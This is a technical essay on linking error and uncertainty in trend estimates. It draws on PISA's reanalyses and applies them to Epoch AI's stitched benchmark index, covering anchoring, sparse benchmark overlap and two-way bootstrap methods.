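German mathematics results show the same problem in a single country. In *Reanalysis of the German PISA Data*, Robitzsch, Lüdtke and colleagues (2020) used only link items and estimated both their difficulty and the trends from German answers alone. Officially, Germany's average rose from 503 points in 2003 to 504 in 2006. In the five national analyses that used all the link items and made no correction for the later move to computers, it rose to between 512 and 517. The official average compares Germany with other countries on each round's full test, whereas the national one measures how German students'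 results changed on repeated questions. Someone who wants to know whether German schools improved has more reason to trust the national one.

PISA has partly responded to this criticism. Since 2015, it has allowed an item to have its own difficulty in a country where it functions very differently, which in effect removes that item from the country's link to the common scale. Supporters argue that this makes trends more precise. That is plausible if a few items deviate greatly and the rest fit well. But simulations that Robitzsch and colleagues cite suggest that it makes trends less precise if country differences follow a normal distribution, with many small deviations and few large ones. Removing items then wastes information, and the result still depends on which items remain. Researchers have not settled on a method. *Estimating trends with differential item functioning* (Engels, Lüdtke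 and Robitzsch, 2026) compares five.

### When slopes change as well as difficulties

PISA's scaling model since 2015 gives items different slopes as well as different difficulties. Official PISA publications had stated that the old link error formula had no simple generalisation to this two-parameter model. Robitzsch derived one, for a method that first matches the average log slope of the link items and then their average difficulty:

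$$\text{LE}(\hat{\mu}) = \sqrt{\frac{\tau_b^2 + (\hat{\mu} - \bar{b})^2\,\tau_a^2 - 2(\hat{\mu} - \bar{b})\,\tau_{ab}}{L}}$$

Here *μ̂* is the average ability of the group being linked, *b̄* is the average difficulty of the link items, *τ_b* and *τ_a* are the standard deviations of the shifts in difficulty and in log slope, and *τ_ab* is their covariance. If the slopes don't change, only *τ_b*/√*L* is left, which has the same form as PISA's first formula.

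The new terms depend on how far the group's ability is from the difficulty of the items. Changes in slope stretch or compress the scale, which moves results most at the ends. With 25 link items, a standard deviation of 0.25 for each kind of shift and a correlation of 0.3 between them, the linking error is 5 points for a group whose average ability matches the items. It is 5.9 points for a group one unit above them and 8.1 points for a group one unit below. A single linking error for every country can therefore be wrong even when all countries share the same drift.

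PISA's link error leaves out the error in linking the unit of the scale. As a proportion of the estimated standard deviation, this error is *τ_a*/√*L*. In the example it is 5%, which makes a 250-point gap between strong and weak students uncertain by about 12 points.

Robitzsch tested the formulas in 48 simulated settings, with 40,000 repetitions of each. The best version performed about as well as the jackknife and didn't require repeating the analysis with each item left out in turn. The simulations excluded sampling error to isolate the linking error, so they check the mathematics but are weaker evidence of how the formulas would perform in a real survey.

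The two-parameter model has another cost. Common estimation methods give some items more weight than others, because those items provide more information about ability. This reduces sampling error if the model is correct, but it makes the trend depend more heavily on the favoured items. If *wᵢ* is the weight of item *i*, and only difficulties shift, the linking error becomes

$$\text{LE}(\hat{\mu}) = \tau_b\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}}{\sum_i w_i}$$

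The linking error from item drift is smallest when all items have equal weight. If ten items have a weight of 3 and ten others a weight of 1, the 20 items protect against drift only as well as 16 equally weighted items would. Robitzsch finds the same lower limit for concurrent calibration, which TIMSS and PIRLS use.

### Several links in a row

Until 2012, PISA linked each new round to an earlier one, so a comparison over many years could pass through several links. In the simplest case, with equal slopes and unrelated drift at each step, the squared linking errors add. If each link has an error of 3 points, the total error is 4.2 points over two links, 6 points over four and 9 points over nine.

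A direct link between the first and last rounds avoids this accumulation, but fewer questions stay in use that long. Suppose neighbouring rounds share 40 questions and the first and last share only 10. With the same amount of drift per question, the direct link has an error of 6 points, no better than the chain of four links. Its error would probably be larger, since the questions have had more time to drift.

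Errors in the unit also build up across links. Four links that each have a 5% error in the unit give a combined error of about 10%. This barely affects the score of a group that has stayed near the scale's starting point, but it makes a gain of 200 points uncertain by about 20. Chains of AI benchmarks have the same problem when models improve a lot between the first link and the last.

The rounds that a chain passes through can also affect the estimated trend. In German reading, 35 items connected 2000 with 2009, but only 24 of them also appeared in 2003 and 2006. Between 2000 and 2009, those 24 became 0.28 units easier for German students, while the other 11 became 0.12 units easier. A chain through 2003 and 2006 uses only the first group, so Robitzsch and colleagues found a larger improvement with a chain than with a method that used both groups. Averaging all 35 items gives 0.23 units,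 about a fifth less than the chain.

Since 2015, PISA has calibrated data from many rounds together, so it can use items that skipped a round. The result no longer depends on a single route for linking the rounds, but it still depends on which items they share.

### The switch to computers

Germany's average PISA science score fell from 524 points in 2012 to 509 in 2015, when the test moved from paper to computers. The decline was 2.7 times its standard error of 5.6 points, which included a link error of 3.9. The average across OECD countries also fell, by 8 points. Either science knowledge had declined quickly in many countries, or the questions were harder on a screen.

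To prepare for this problem, PISA ran a trial before the 2015 survey in which it randomly gave students the questions on paper or on a computer. Questions were harder on a computer on average, but when analysts pooled the data from all countries, they found a subset that seemed unaffected. PISA used that subset to link the two modes. This approach assumes that computers affected students in every country in the same way.

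Robitzsch and colleagues checked this assumption with the German part of the trial, in which 517 students worked on paper and 506 on computers. Science questions were 0.23 standard deviations harder on a computer, or about 23 PISA points. Even the science questions assumed to be unaffected were 0.17 standard deviations harder. In mathematics and reading, the effects on such questions were smaller and not statistically significant.

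The researchers then recalculated the German trends from 2012 to 2015 in 12 ways:

| Treatment of the switch to computers | Change in science | Change in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Official PISA result | −15 | −8 |
| German data, no correction | −13 to −21 | −12 to −16 |
| Only "unaffected" questions as links | −10 to −18 | −1 to −9 |
| Correction from the German trial | +4 to +7 | −1 to +2 |

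The official 95% interval for science runs from −26 to −4 points, so it excludes all three results that use the German correction. The link error would have to be much larger to include the effect of the switch on Germany.

But the German trial was small. It compared about 340 students in each mode in science, and its estimated effect had a standard error of 0.08 standard deviations, or roughly 8 points. The corrected trend is therefore very uncertain, and German students' performance in science may well have declined somewhat. The trial still undermines the claim that PISA had established a 15-point decline.

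Resampling the questions would have given little protection, as with the 1986 reading anomaly. The switch had its largest average effect in science, where the effect also varied least between questions.

When PISA revises a framework, it adds questions about skills that earlier rounds did not test, and these cannot serve as link items. The international trend then depends on the older questions, even if students have changed more in the new areas. Countries that are unusually good at the new material can still gain, although nobody measured their skill in it before. Because the link error is calculated from shared questions, it does not measure how different the trend would have been if the earlier test had covered the new skills.

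### Trends under other defensible choices

Analysts also have to choose a model, a calibration sample and a linking method. PISA's standard errors treat these choices as given. Gebhardt and Adams (2007), in *The influence of equating methodology on reported trends in PISA*, examined what happened to the trends between 2000 and 2003 under different ones. PISA had used one set of item difficulties for all countries. Gebhardt and Adams instead scaled the two rounds together, but separately for each country. They also compared ordinary averages with averages adjusted for changes in students' backgrounds, and this adjustment led to some different conclusions about trends, both for whole countries and for groups within them. (That part of the disagreement is about which change to measure. An adjusted trend asks how results would have changed if the student population had stayed the same.)

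Later recalculations of PISA mathematics results for 2003 to 2012 varied four choices: which questions to include, which countries to use for calibration, how to estimate each question's difficulty, and whether to calibrate the rounds together or in a chain. Combining these choices produced 32 versions of each country's average. For 13 selected countries, including the differences between versions raised the typical standard error of an average from 2.36 points with the OECD's method to 3.73. Finland's 2012 average differed most from the OECD method's result, by 4.4 points.

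Trends depended most on whether the analysis used all 158 mathematics questions or only the 34 that had appeared in every round. The other three choices usually mattered much less, which supports the emphasis on link items in the theory of linking error. However, the 32 versions are not a random sample of all reasonable analyses, so 3.73 is only a rough estimate of the total uncertainty.

In the German data, Robitzsch and colleagues likewise conclude that switching from equal to varying slopes made little difference to trends. In science, the switch changed the 2012–2015 trend by only about 1 point when they calibrated the rounds together, but by 5 to 8 points when they calibrated each round separately.

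A new linking method can leave PISA's country rankings almost unchanged and still change which trends are significant. When analysts replaced the old linking method for mathematics with concurrent calibration, the rank correlation between the two sets of country averages was 0.994. However, with a threshold of 10.4 points, as in the earlier example for reading between 2015 and 2018, a 2-point change in the estimate is enough to turn a non-significant 9-point rise into a significant 11-point rise.

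## What links old and new AI benchmarks in a stitched index?

The ECI links benchmarks through AI models tested on several of them, since these models' scores indicate how much harder one benchmark is than another. How well the index compares old models with new ones depends on how many such links there are and whether they connect the periods being compared.

The ECI uses the same curve as the school surveys, with a whole benchmark in place of a question:

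$$\text{expected score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

*C_m* is the capability of model *m*, *D_b* is the difficulty of benchmark *b* and *α_b* is the benchmark's slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI have a slope of 0.21. For its expected score to rise from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more ECI points of capability on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI. The steeper benchmark better separates models of similar capability, but over a narrower range.

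Even WeirdML's range is too narrow to cover the whole history of the index. LLaMA-7B, a small Meta model from February 2023, has an ECI of 96, and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, has an ECI of 162. On WeirdML, the expected scores would be about 2% for LLaMA-7B and 80% for Claude Fable 5. On ARC-AGI, they would be practically zero and 97%.

Scores near 0% or 100% contain little information because the curve is almost flat there. The forum post *A benchmark is a sensor* estimates how little by dividing a benchmark's noise by the steepness of its curve:

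$$\text{error in } C_m \approx \frac{\sigma_b}{\alpha_b\, p\,(1-p)}$$

Here *p* is the expected score and *σ_b* is the typical gap between actual and expected scores. In the post's example, a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, locates a model to within 0.75 ECI points, while a score of 95% locates it only to within 4 points. This calculation assumes equal noise at every score. In Epoch AI's own model, noise shrinks as scores approach 0% or 100%. The 95% score would then be only 2.3 times less precise than the 50% score, instead of five times.

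Perfect scores are especially hard to convert into a capability because no finite capability has an expected score of 100%. Epoch AI treats them as 99.9%. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, that score corresponds to a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, whereas 99% would correspond to 22 points. Tim H (2026) found that this choice affects the index, in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*.

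### Seven benchmarks in the middle

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method behind the ECI, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scores cover about a fifth of the 6,802 possible model-benchmark pairs. The average model had scores on seven benchmarks. The researchers dropped models with scores on three or fewer, which do little to connect benchmarks.

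The total matters less than where the overlaps are. Ho and colleagues chart how many models each pair of benchmarks has in common, with the benchmarks in order of release, and the release dates alone already point to a weak spot. Of the 39 benchmarks in their lists, 10 came out between 2016 and 2019 and 22 in 2024 or 2025. Only seven came out in the four years between: MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, CommonsenseQA 2.0, ScienceQA, BIG-Bench Hard and GPQA Diamond. Much of the connection between the two larger groups has to run through these seven, and the researchers had little data for CommonsenseQA 2.0. (Release dates are only a rough guide. ARC-AGI dates from 2019, but its difficulty matches the level of the best models from spring 2025.)

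The data also contain only a handful of early models, from between 2019 and 2023, with around 100 scores. Ho and colleagues left these models out of their main analysis. When they included them, they estimated the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at about 1.0 units on the paper's scale and the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at only 0.6, whereas many users had the impression that the earlier jump was larger. The researchers suggest that users may have been less impressed by GPT-5 because there were many notable releases between it and GPT-4, but also that the estimates for the earlier models are especially unreliable.

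Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so most scores on them lie on the flat lower part of the curve. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated these benchmarks' difficulty somewhat.

An outside reconstruction, *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, has even sparser data. It uses more benchmarks, counts each reasoning-effort setting of a model as a separate test-taker, and adds groups of humans. Its table of scores is only 6% full, with about six scores per test-taker. Eight of its older question-answering benchmarks have no results from any model released after mid-2024, so they have no direct link to current frontier models.

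The lab proposes running these old benchmarks on current models. That would fill gaps in the table but probably add little precision, because models from mid-2024 and earlier already scored around 90% on most of them. Running models of middling capability on benchmarks that are neither trivial nor impossible for them would be more useful for linking. Epoch AI now applies a similar standard, including a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90% after an adjustment for guessing and the like.

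### How error builds up between eras

Each score estimates the distance from a model's capability to a benchmark's difficulty. To compare two models, the analyst adds and subtracts these distances along a route that connects them. Suppose each distance has a standard error of 4 ECI points. The formula above gives this value for a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 if scores near the 50% mark typically miss the curve by 10 percentage points.

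If an old model and a new model have taken the same benchmark, the comparison uses two scores and has a standard error of 4 × √2, or 5.7 points. If they have no benchmark in common, it needs a bridge model that has taken one benchmark from each of them. The route then uses four scores, and the error is 8 points. In general, a route through *k* benchmarks uses 2*k* scores, so with an error of *s* for each score

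$$\text{error of the route} = s\sqrt{2k}$$

A route through four benchmarks would have an error of 11.3 points.

Parallel routes reduce the error. If several routes share no scores and their errors are independent, the best weighted average of them satisfies

$$\frac{1}{\text{error}^2} = \sum_{r} \frac{1}{\text{error}_r^2}$$

where *r* runs over the routes. Four separate routes with an error of 8 points each give a combined error of 4. (Squared errors behave like electrical resistances, which add up in series and shrink in parallel.)

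However, if all four bridge models connect the same two benchmarks, the error falls only from 8 points to 6.3, because all four routes share the old model's one score on the old benchmark and the new model's one score on the new benchmark. Even an unlimited number of bridge models would leave an error of 5.7 points, and reducing it further would require more scores for the old and new models.

Fitting all the scores at once, as Epoch AI does, uses every available route but doesn't make the routes' errors independent. If developers have trained recent models on material that resembles several new benchmarks, all the routes through those benchmarks are off in the same direction. If the errors of the four separate routes had a correlation of 0.5, their combined error would be 6.3 points, not 4. PISA has the same problem with questions that share a text.

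Ho and colleagues looked for this kind of distortion by comparing two groups of benchmarks from 2024 and later: those on which at least one leading developer had reported a result and those on which none had. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, or roughly 3 ECI points. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced similar differences (the average *p*-value was 0.22), so the gap does not prove that developers had optimised for particular benchmarks. But the groups contained only 9 and 10 benchmarks, too few to rule out a bias of 3 points.

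These calculations also treat the slopes as known, but Epoch AI has to estimate them from the same scores. An error in the slope of a benchmark in the middle of a route stretches or compresses the distance between the models on either side of it.

### Differences from PISA

AI benchmarks have a clear advantage over school surveys because the same model can take an old benchmark and a new one without having learned anything in between, as long as its developer keeps it available. NAEP's bridge studies could only approximate this. PISA tests different students in each round, so it depends on repeated questions to link the rounds.

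PISA has better data in most other respects. It includes students' answers to individual questions, so analysts can see which questions have drifted. The ECI uses one score per benchmark because question-level results are unavailable for many benchmarks. If some of a benchmark's problems leak into training data, the overall score rises, and analysts can't tell from the index which problems caused the increase.

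Using whole benchmarks also makes their weights somewhat arbitrary. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even though the questions would be the same. MMLU, which has about 16,000 questions, and a test with a hundred each enter the calculation as a single benchmark.

PISA also draws random samples of students from a defined population, while the ECI uses whatever results are available. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. In its launch post, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it acknowledged that coverage is spottier for smaller models because it prioritizes the frontier. Some scores come from developers, who may choose to publish the flattering ones. Epoch AI tries to counter this by running its own evaluations and collecting scores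 from independent leaderboards, which report results whether or not they are flattering.

The benchmarks aren't independent of the models either, as the forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out. People who write a new benchmark usually aim it at what current models cannot do, and developers then work on those weaknesses. Robitzsch's defence of an imaginary pool of items works for the ECI too, but a pool of benchmarks is harder to imagine because its contents keep changing in response to the models.

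PISA normally leaves its published scores alone, but the ECI has no separate rounds, and each update re-estimates every score. A model's score can therefore change even if nobody has tested it again. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* listed GPT-5 nano, at its high reasoning setting, at 138.8 in an earlier release. By September 2026, Epoch AI listed GPT-5 nano at 141.1. Some of that increase may come from a switch to one value per model, based on its best score on each benchmark. Trend calculations should use scores from a single release.

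### Two anchor models set the unit

As in the school surveys, somebody has to choose the zero and the unit of the scale. The unit is arbitrary because doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves all the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a benchmark from 2019, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The ECI uses its two anchor models instead. If *C_S* and *C_G* are the raw capabilities of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, then

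$$\text{ECI}_m = 130 + 20 \times \frac{C_m - C_S}{C_G - C_S}$$

The formula gives 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5, whatever their raw values. In the paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a raw capability of 1.81 and GPT-5, at its high setting, has 2.65. The difference of 0.84 spans 20 ECI points, so each point is 0.042 raw units. GPT-4's raw capability of 1.60 therefore converts to an ECI of 125, and Claude 2's 1.40 converts to 120. Both are within about a point of the values Epoch AI published in September 2026.

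The distance of 0.84 is itself an estimate. If new data raised the raw estimate for GPT-5 by 0.04 and changed nothing else, GPT-5 would stay at 150 by definition, and every other model would move about 4.5% closer to 130. Claude Fable 5 would lose 1.5 points, LLaMA-7B would gain 1.5, and GPT-4 would barely move.

More generally, let *e_m*, *e_S* and *e_G* be the errors in the three raw capabilities, converted to ECI points. For small errors,

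$$\text{error in ECI}_m \approx e_m - (1 - x)\,e_S - x\,e_G, \qquad x = \frac{\text{ECI}_m - 130}{20}$$

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, *x* is 0 and *e_m* equals *e_S*, so the error is zero. GPT-5's error cancels in the same way. For models between these two anchors, each anchor's error has a weight of at most 1, but the weights grow outside that range. For Claude Fable 5, *x* is 1.6, so any error in GPT-5's raw capability has a weight of 1.6. For LLaMA-7B, *x* is −1.7, so any error in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's raw capability has a weight of 2.7.

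A change in the unit can be hard to notice because it doesn't change the ranking of models, so a stable ranking is poor evidence that a trend is stable. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used a similar capability scale to estimate how fast quality-adjusted AI prices are falling. When benchmarks with signs of contamination were left out, the new ranking of models had a correlation of 0.998 with the original. But the spacing between models changed enough to move the annual price trend by 0.49 log points, when the headline estimate was a fall of 0.73 log points (about 52%) a year.

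The spacing also depends on the shape of the curve. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a gain from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that these intervals come from modelling assumptions. The original paper gives this some support. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted the scores about as well as the S-shaped curve, and Ho and colleagues' data could not settle which shape is right.

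### Anchoring and sparse data

The 90% intervals that Epoch AI published in September 2026, calculated from 500 bootstrap samples, are about 2 points wide for GPT-5.1 and 18 for LLaMA-7B. Distance from the anchors explains part of that difference. The last column of the table below shows how wide each interval would be if anchoring were the only difference between models. It assumes that every model's raw capability, including each anchor's, has an independent standard error of 1 ECI point, a value chosen to match the interval for GLM-4.7.

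| Model | ECI | 90% interval | Width | Width with equally good data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 96.0 | 85.6–103.4 | 17.8 | 11.0 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 | 9.3 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 129.4 | 125.0–131.2 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (December 2024) | 135.2 | 124.3–136.9 | 12.6 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (February 2025) | 135.8 | 132.7–137.6 | 4.9 | 4.1 |
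| Qwen3-Max | 143.8 | 140.5–157.8 | 17.3 | 4.1 |
| GLM-4.7 | 143.9 | 141.6–145.7 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 149.6 | 148.6–150.8 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 150 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | 6.4 | 6.6 |

Qwen3-Max and GLM-4.7 have almost the same ECI, so anchoring affects them equally. The interval for Qwen3-Max is four times as wide as that for GLM-4.7, extending 14 points above its estimate but only 3 below, probably because Qwen3-Max has few informative scores or scores that disagree with each other. The two versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash differ in the same way.

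Anchoring and data of ordinary quality would be enough to explain the published width of Claude Fable 5's interval. The match may be partly luck, because fewer benchmarks can measure models at that level well. The intervals for GPT-4 and LLaMA-7B are much wider than expected from anchoring. To reproduce them, the standard errors of the models' own raw capabilities would have to be about 2.6 points for GPT-4 and 4.4 for LLaMA-7B, instead of 1, which fits with the limited data on early models. Better data on LLaMA-7B alone could narrow its interval to about 11 points. Narrowing it further would also take more precise estimates for the anchors, especially Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

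GPT-5.1 has a narrower interval than the calculation predicts. It was probably tested on many of the same benchmarks as GPT-5, in which case they share some errors, which cancel. Scoring close to an anchor isn't enough to narrow the interval, since GPT-4o is less than a point away from Claude 3.5 Sonnet but has an interval 6 points wide.

Errors in the anchors affect all the other models, so two models can be distinguishable even when their intervals overlap. Claude Opus 5, at 161.6, has nearly the same ECI as Claude Fable 5, so an error in the anchors moves both by nearly the same amount. Under the table's assumptions, the difference between them has a standard error of 1.4 points, about half of what treating the two published intervals as independent would give. Link error cancels in the same way in comparisons between countries within one PISA round. Álvarez and Barry (2026), in *Updating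 the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, name direct comparison between models as one benefit of the new method that Epoch AI introduced in November 2026.

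## How can uncertainty be estimated by resampling benchmarks and models?

A bootstrap's standard error depends on what is redrawn. In the example with question D, redrawing students gave a standard error of 0.014 and redrawing questions gave 0.18. For a stitched index, one can redraw runs, questions, benchmarks or models, and each choice measures a different source of uncertainty. The error from redrawing benchmarks is the closest equivalent to PISA's linking error.

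### Runs, questions, benchmarks and models

Resampling repeated runs shows how much a model's score would change if it were run on the same test again. AI models usually answer with some randomness, so Epoch AI runs most of them 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55% on average, with a standard error of 3 points.

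Hardly any of those 3 points can come from variation between runs. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so 16 runs give 3,168 answers. Even if every answer were an independent coin toss, the standard error would be only 0.9 points. The published figure makes sense only if it also includes uncertainty from the choice of questions, which is how much the model's score might differ on another 198 questions of the same kind. For a score near 50%, that uncertainty can reach 3.6 points with 198 questions, but only 0.4 points with the 16,000 in MMLU. A difference of 3.6 percentage points corresponds to about 1.4 ECI points on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1.

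Resampling runs or questions doesn't capture differences in how people run the test. Anthropic reported 65% for the same model on the same benchmark, and Epoch AI attributes the 10-percentage-point difference to evaluation settings. With a slope of 0.1, that difference would correspond to about 4 ECI points.

Resampling benchmarks shows how the index might have looked with other, similar benchmarks. Like PISA's formula for units, this method treats related questions as a group, because all the questions in a benchmark may become easier together.

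Resampling models shows whether the benchmarks' estimated difficulties depend on which models were tested on them. The nearest equivalent in PISA is the choice of countries for the calibration. The choice of models matters more in the ECI, where two benchmarks are linked only if some model was tested on both or a chain of other benchmarks connects them. A full estimate of linking error for a stitched index therefore has to vary the models as well as the benchmarks.

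### Five benchmarks, one gap

Suppose an old model and a new one have both taken the same five benchmarks, which put the gap between them at 8, 11, 12, 14 and 20 ECI points. The average is 13. The five gaps differ from it by −5, −2, −1, 1 and 7, and the squares of these differences add up to 80. The standard error is then

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{5}} = \frac{\sqrt{80/4}}{\sqrt{5}} = \frac{4.47}{2.24} = 2$$

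This is PISA's first formula with benchmarks in place of questions. An interval of two standard errors on either side runs from 9 to 17 points. With so few benchmarks, the standard deviation of 4.47 is a rough estimate. The usual correction, Student's *t* distribution, widens the interval to 7.4–18.6 points.

If runs and questions together gave each of the five gaps a standard error of 1 point, an analyst who considered only that source of error would calculate a standard error of 1/√5, or 0.45, for the average and report an interval from about 12.1 to 13.9. None of the five gaps lies inside that interval, although those of 12 and 14 are just outside it.

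The standard error of 2 already includes noise from runs and questions, which helped spread the five gaps apart, so adding the 0.45 would count that noise twice. Without the noise, the standard error would be √(20 − 1)/√5, or 1.95, so nearly all the uncertainty here comes from real disagreement between benchmarks.

The short formula works because both models were tested on all five benchmarks. In the ECI, models from different eras may have no benchmarks in common, so estimating the uncertainty of the gap between their scores requires repeating the whole fit.

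### A two-way bootstrap

A bootstrap over both benchmarks and models could go as follows:

1. Draw benchmarks at random with replacement, as many as the data contain. Separately, do the same with models.
2. Give each score a weight equal to the number of times its benchmark came up, multiplied by the number of times its model came up. If the benchmark came up twice and the model three times, the score counts six times.
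3. Refit all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to the weighted scores.
4. Use the refitted benchmark curves to score every model again, including models that did not come up in the draw.
5. Re-anchor the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.
6. Calculate the result of interest, such as the gap between two models or the slope of the frontier trend.
7. Repeat steps 1 to 6 perhaps 1,000 times. The 5th and 95th percentiles of the results give a 90% interval.

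The refit in step 3 lets the draws reflect linking error. If the analyst kept the original difficulties and only rescored the models, the link between old and new benchmarks would be the same in every draw.

Without step 4, only 40% of draws would contain both anchors, because a random draw leaves out any given model about 37% of the time. If a draw left out the best model of its time, a weaker one would take its place on the frontier, and the trend would change even though nobody doubts that the better model existed.

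Re-anchoring in every draw carries the anchors' errors into the estimates for all the other models. It also makes the draws comparable, since each refit would otherwise have its own arbitrary zero and unit.

### Data crossed in two directions

Every score belongs both to a benchmark and to a model, and statisticians call such data crossed. It may seem simpler to put all the scores in one pile and redraw them individually, but that badly understates the uncertainty. For the average of a complete table with *B* benchmarks and *M* models, the true squared standard error is

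$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{\sigma_B^2}{B} + \frac{\sigma_M^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{BM}$$

where *σ_B* describes differences between benchmarks, *σ_M* differences between models and *σ_E* the remaining noise in individual scores. Redrawing individual scores in effect divides all three terms by *BM*. It treats 20 scores on one benchmark as if they came from 20 different benchmarks.

With 10 benchmarks, 20 models and each *σ* equal to 4 points, the true standard error is 1.57 points. Redrawing individual scores gives an estimate of about 0.49 points, less than a third of the true value. The two-way bootstrap gives about 1.62 points.

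The small excess in the standard error is unavoidable. Peter McCullagh proved in 2000 that no bootstrap is exact for crossed data, even for something as simple as an average. In 2007, Art Owen showed that redrawing rows and columns separately comes close, including in tables with many gaps. This two-way method counts the noise variance three times, because the weight of each score is the product of two random counts and varies more than either of them. If all the variation were noise, the standard error would be 1.7 times its correct value. The method therefore overstates uncertainty, most of all when individual scores are noisy and benchmarks otherwise agree.

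### Near-duplicates and lost bridges

The bootstrap also assumes that each benchmark is a separate piece of evidence. Suppose we split each of the five benchmarks in the earlier example into two similar halves. There would be ten gaps, with each old value appearing twice. The average would still be 13 points, but the standard error would fall from 2 to 1.3 even though the split added no new information.

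Real benchmarks overlap less neatly. OSWorld and OSUniverse, both in Ho and colleagues' data, test whether a model can operate a computer through its screen. Four other benchmarks in the data contain only mathematics problems. An analyst can resample groups of related benchmarks instead of single ones, as PISA did with units, but has to decide how broad to make the groups. Broad groups account for shared errors better, but there are fewer of them, so the interval is less reliable.

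One useful check is how much a model's position depends on the subject. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, based on subsets of the ECI's benchmarks. It explains that a model can score 160 in mathematics and 155 overall if it does less well on other benchmarks. A random sample with unusually many mathematics benchmarks would raise such a model's overall score.

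A harder problem arises when a draw omits the benchmarks that connect two eras. With 38 benchmarks, any given one is missing from 36% of draws. If only one benchmark linked old and new models, the draws without it would contain no information about the difference in capability between them.

Ho and colleagues' data have seven benchmarks from the sparse middle period. A typical draw contains four or five of them, but about one draw in 20 contains two or fewer. In those draws, models tested on benchmarks from both the early and late eras may still connect the two parts of the scale, but the connection is much weaker.

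The software may not warn the analyst when a draw leaves two groups of models with no data connecting them. Ho and colleagues' fit penalizes large parameter values, so it can still return a distance between the groups, but the penalty then determines that distance. Discarding the disconnected draws makes the interval too narrow, because it removes the cases in which the link is weakest.

A better option is to give every benchmark a random positive weight, averaging 1, instead of a whole number of copies. No benchmark then drops out completely, although some have very little influence in a given draw. A standard choice is to draw the weights from an exponential distribution, which makes them vary about as much as the counts in an ordinary bootstrap. Models can be weighted in the same way.

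Adding benchmarks does not by itself strengthen a weak link between two sets of scores. The reference page *Epoch AI* describes a version of the index that Anthropic built for internal use, with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the models came from public data and most of the benchmarks were internal, so few scores connected the two. Anthropic's scores are therefore not directly comparable with the public ones.

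### Epoch AI's error bars and subset test from 2025

Epoch AI has approached the uncertainty in four ways:

| Date | Method | What varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Raise the fitting loss by 5% | One capability or difficulty at a time | Scores, benchmarks and models |
| 2025 | 100 random benchmark subsets | Benchmarks | Models |
| September 2026 | 500 bootstrap samples | Probably benchmarks or individual scores | Shape of the curve |
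| Since November 2026 | Bayesian model | Capabilities, difficulties, slopes and noise levels | Choice of benchmarks, shape of the curve |

The first error bars came from a sensitivity check by Ho and colleagues. They moved one model's capability away from its best estimate until the fitting loss, which measures the squared gaps between actual and predicted scores, had increased by 5%. They used the size of the move as the error bar, and did the same for each benchmark's difficulty.

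These bars show which estimates the data determine poorly, but the 5% threshold doesn't correspond to a fixed probability. In an ordinary least-squares fit, moving one estimate by *z* standard errors, with everything else held fixed, adds *z*² times the noise variance to the loss. With 1,324 scores and about 250 free parameters, the total loss is about 1,070 times the noise variance. Five per cent of that is about 54, which gives a *z* of 7.3. The bars therefore extend more than seven standard errors if the threshold refers to the total loss, but only about half a standard error if it refers to the loss from one model's own seven or so scores.

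A threshold based on the total loss can also widen a model's error bar when data is added only for other models. If Epoch AI doubled the amount of data without adding any scores for a particular model, five per cent of the loss would be twice as large, and that model's error bar would grow by about 40%, even though the evidence about it was no worse.

The test on random subsets of benchmarks comes much closer to measuring linking error. In each of 100 runs, Ho and colleagues dropped a random fraction of the benchmarks, refitted the index and recalculated how fast the capability of frontier models was rising. The median slope was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 from the full data, and 95% of the slopes lay between 0.43 and 0.64. On the ECI scale, the median is about 13 points a year and the 95% range is about 10 to 15.

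Whether this range is the right width depends on how many benchmarks they dropped, which the paper does not state. If *f* is the fraction dropped, then for a simple average

$$\text{spread of subset results} = \text{standard error} \times \sqrt{\frac{f}{1-f}}$$

In the example with five gaps, leaving out one benchmark at a time gives averages between 11.25 and 14.25 points. Their standard deviation is 1, half the true standard error of 2, because subsets that share most of their benchmarks have similar averages. The spread matches the standard error only when *f* is one half.

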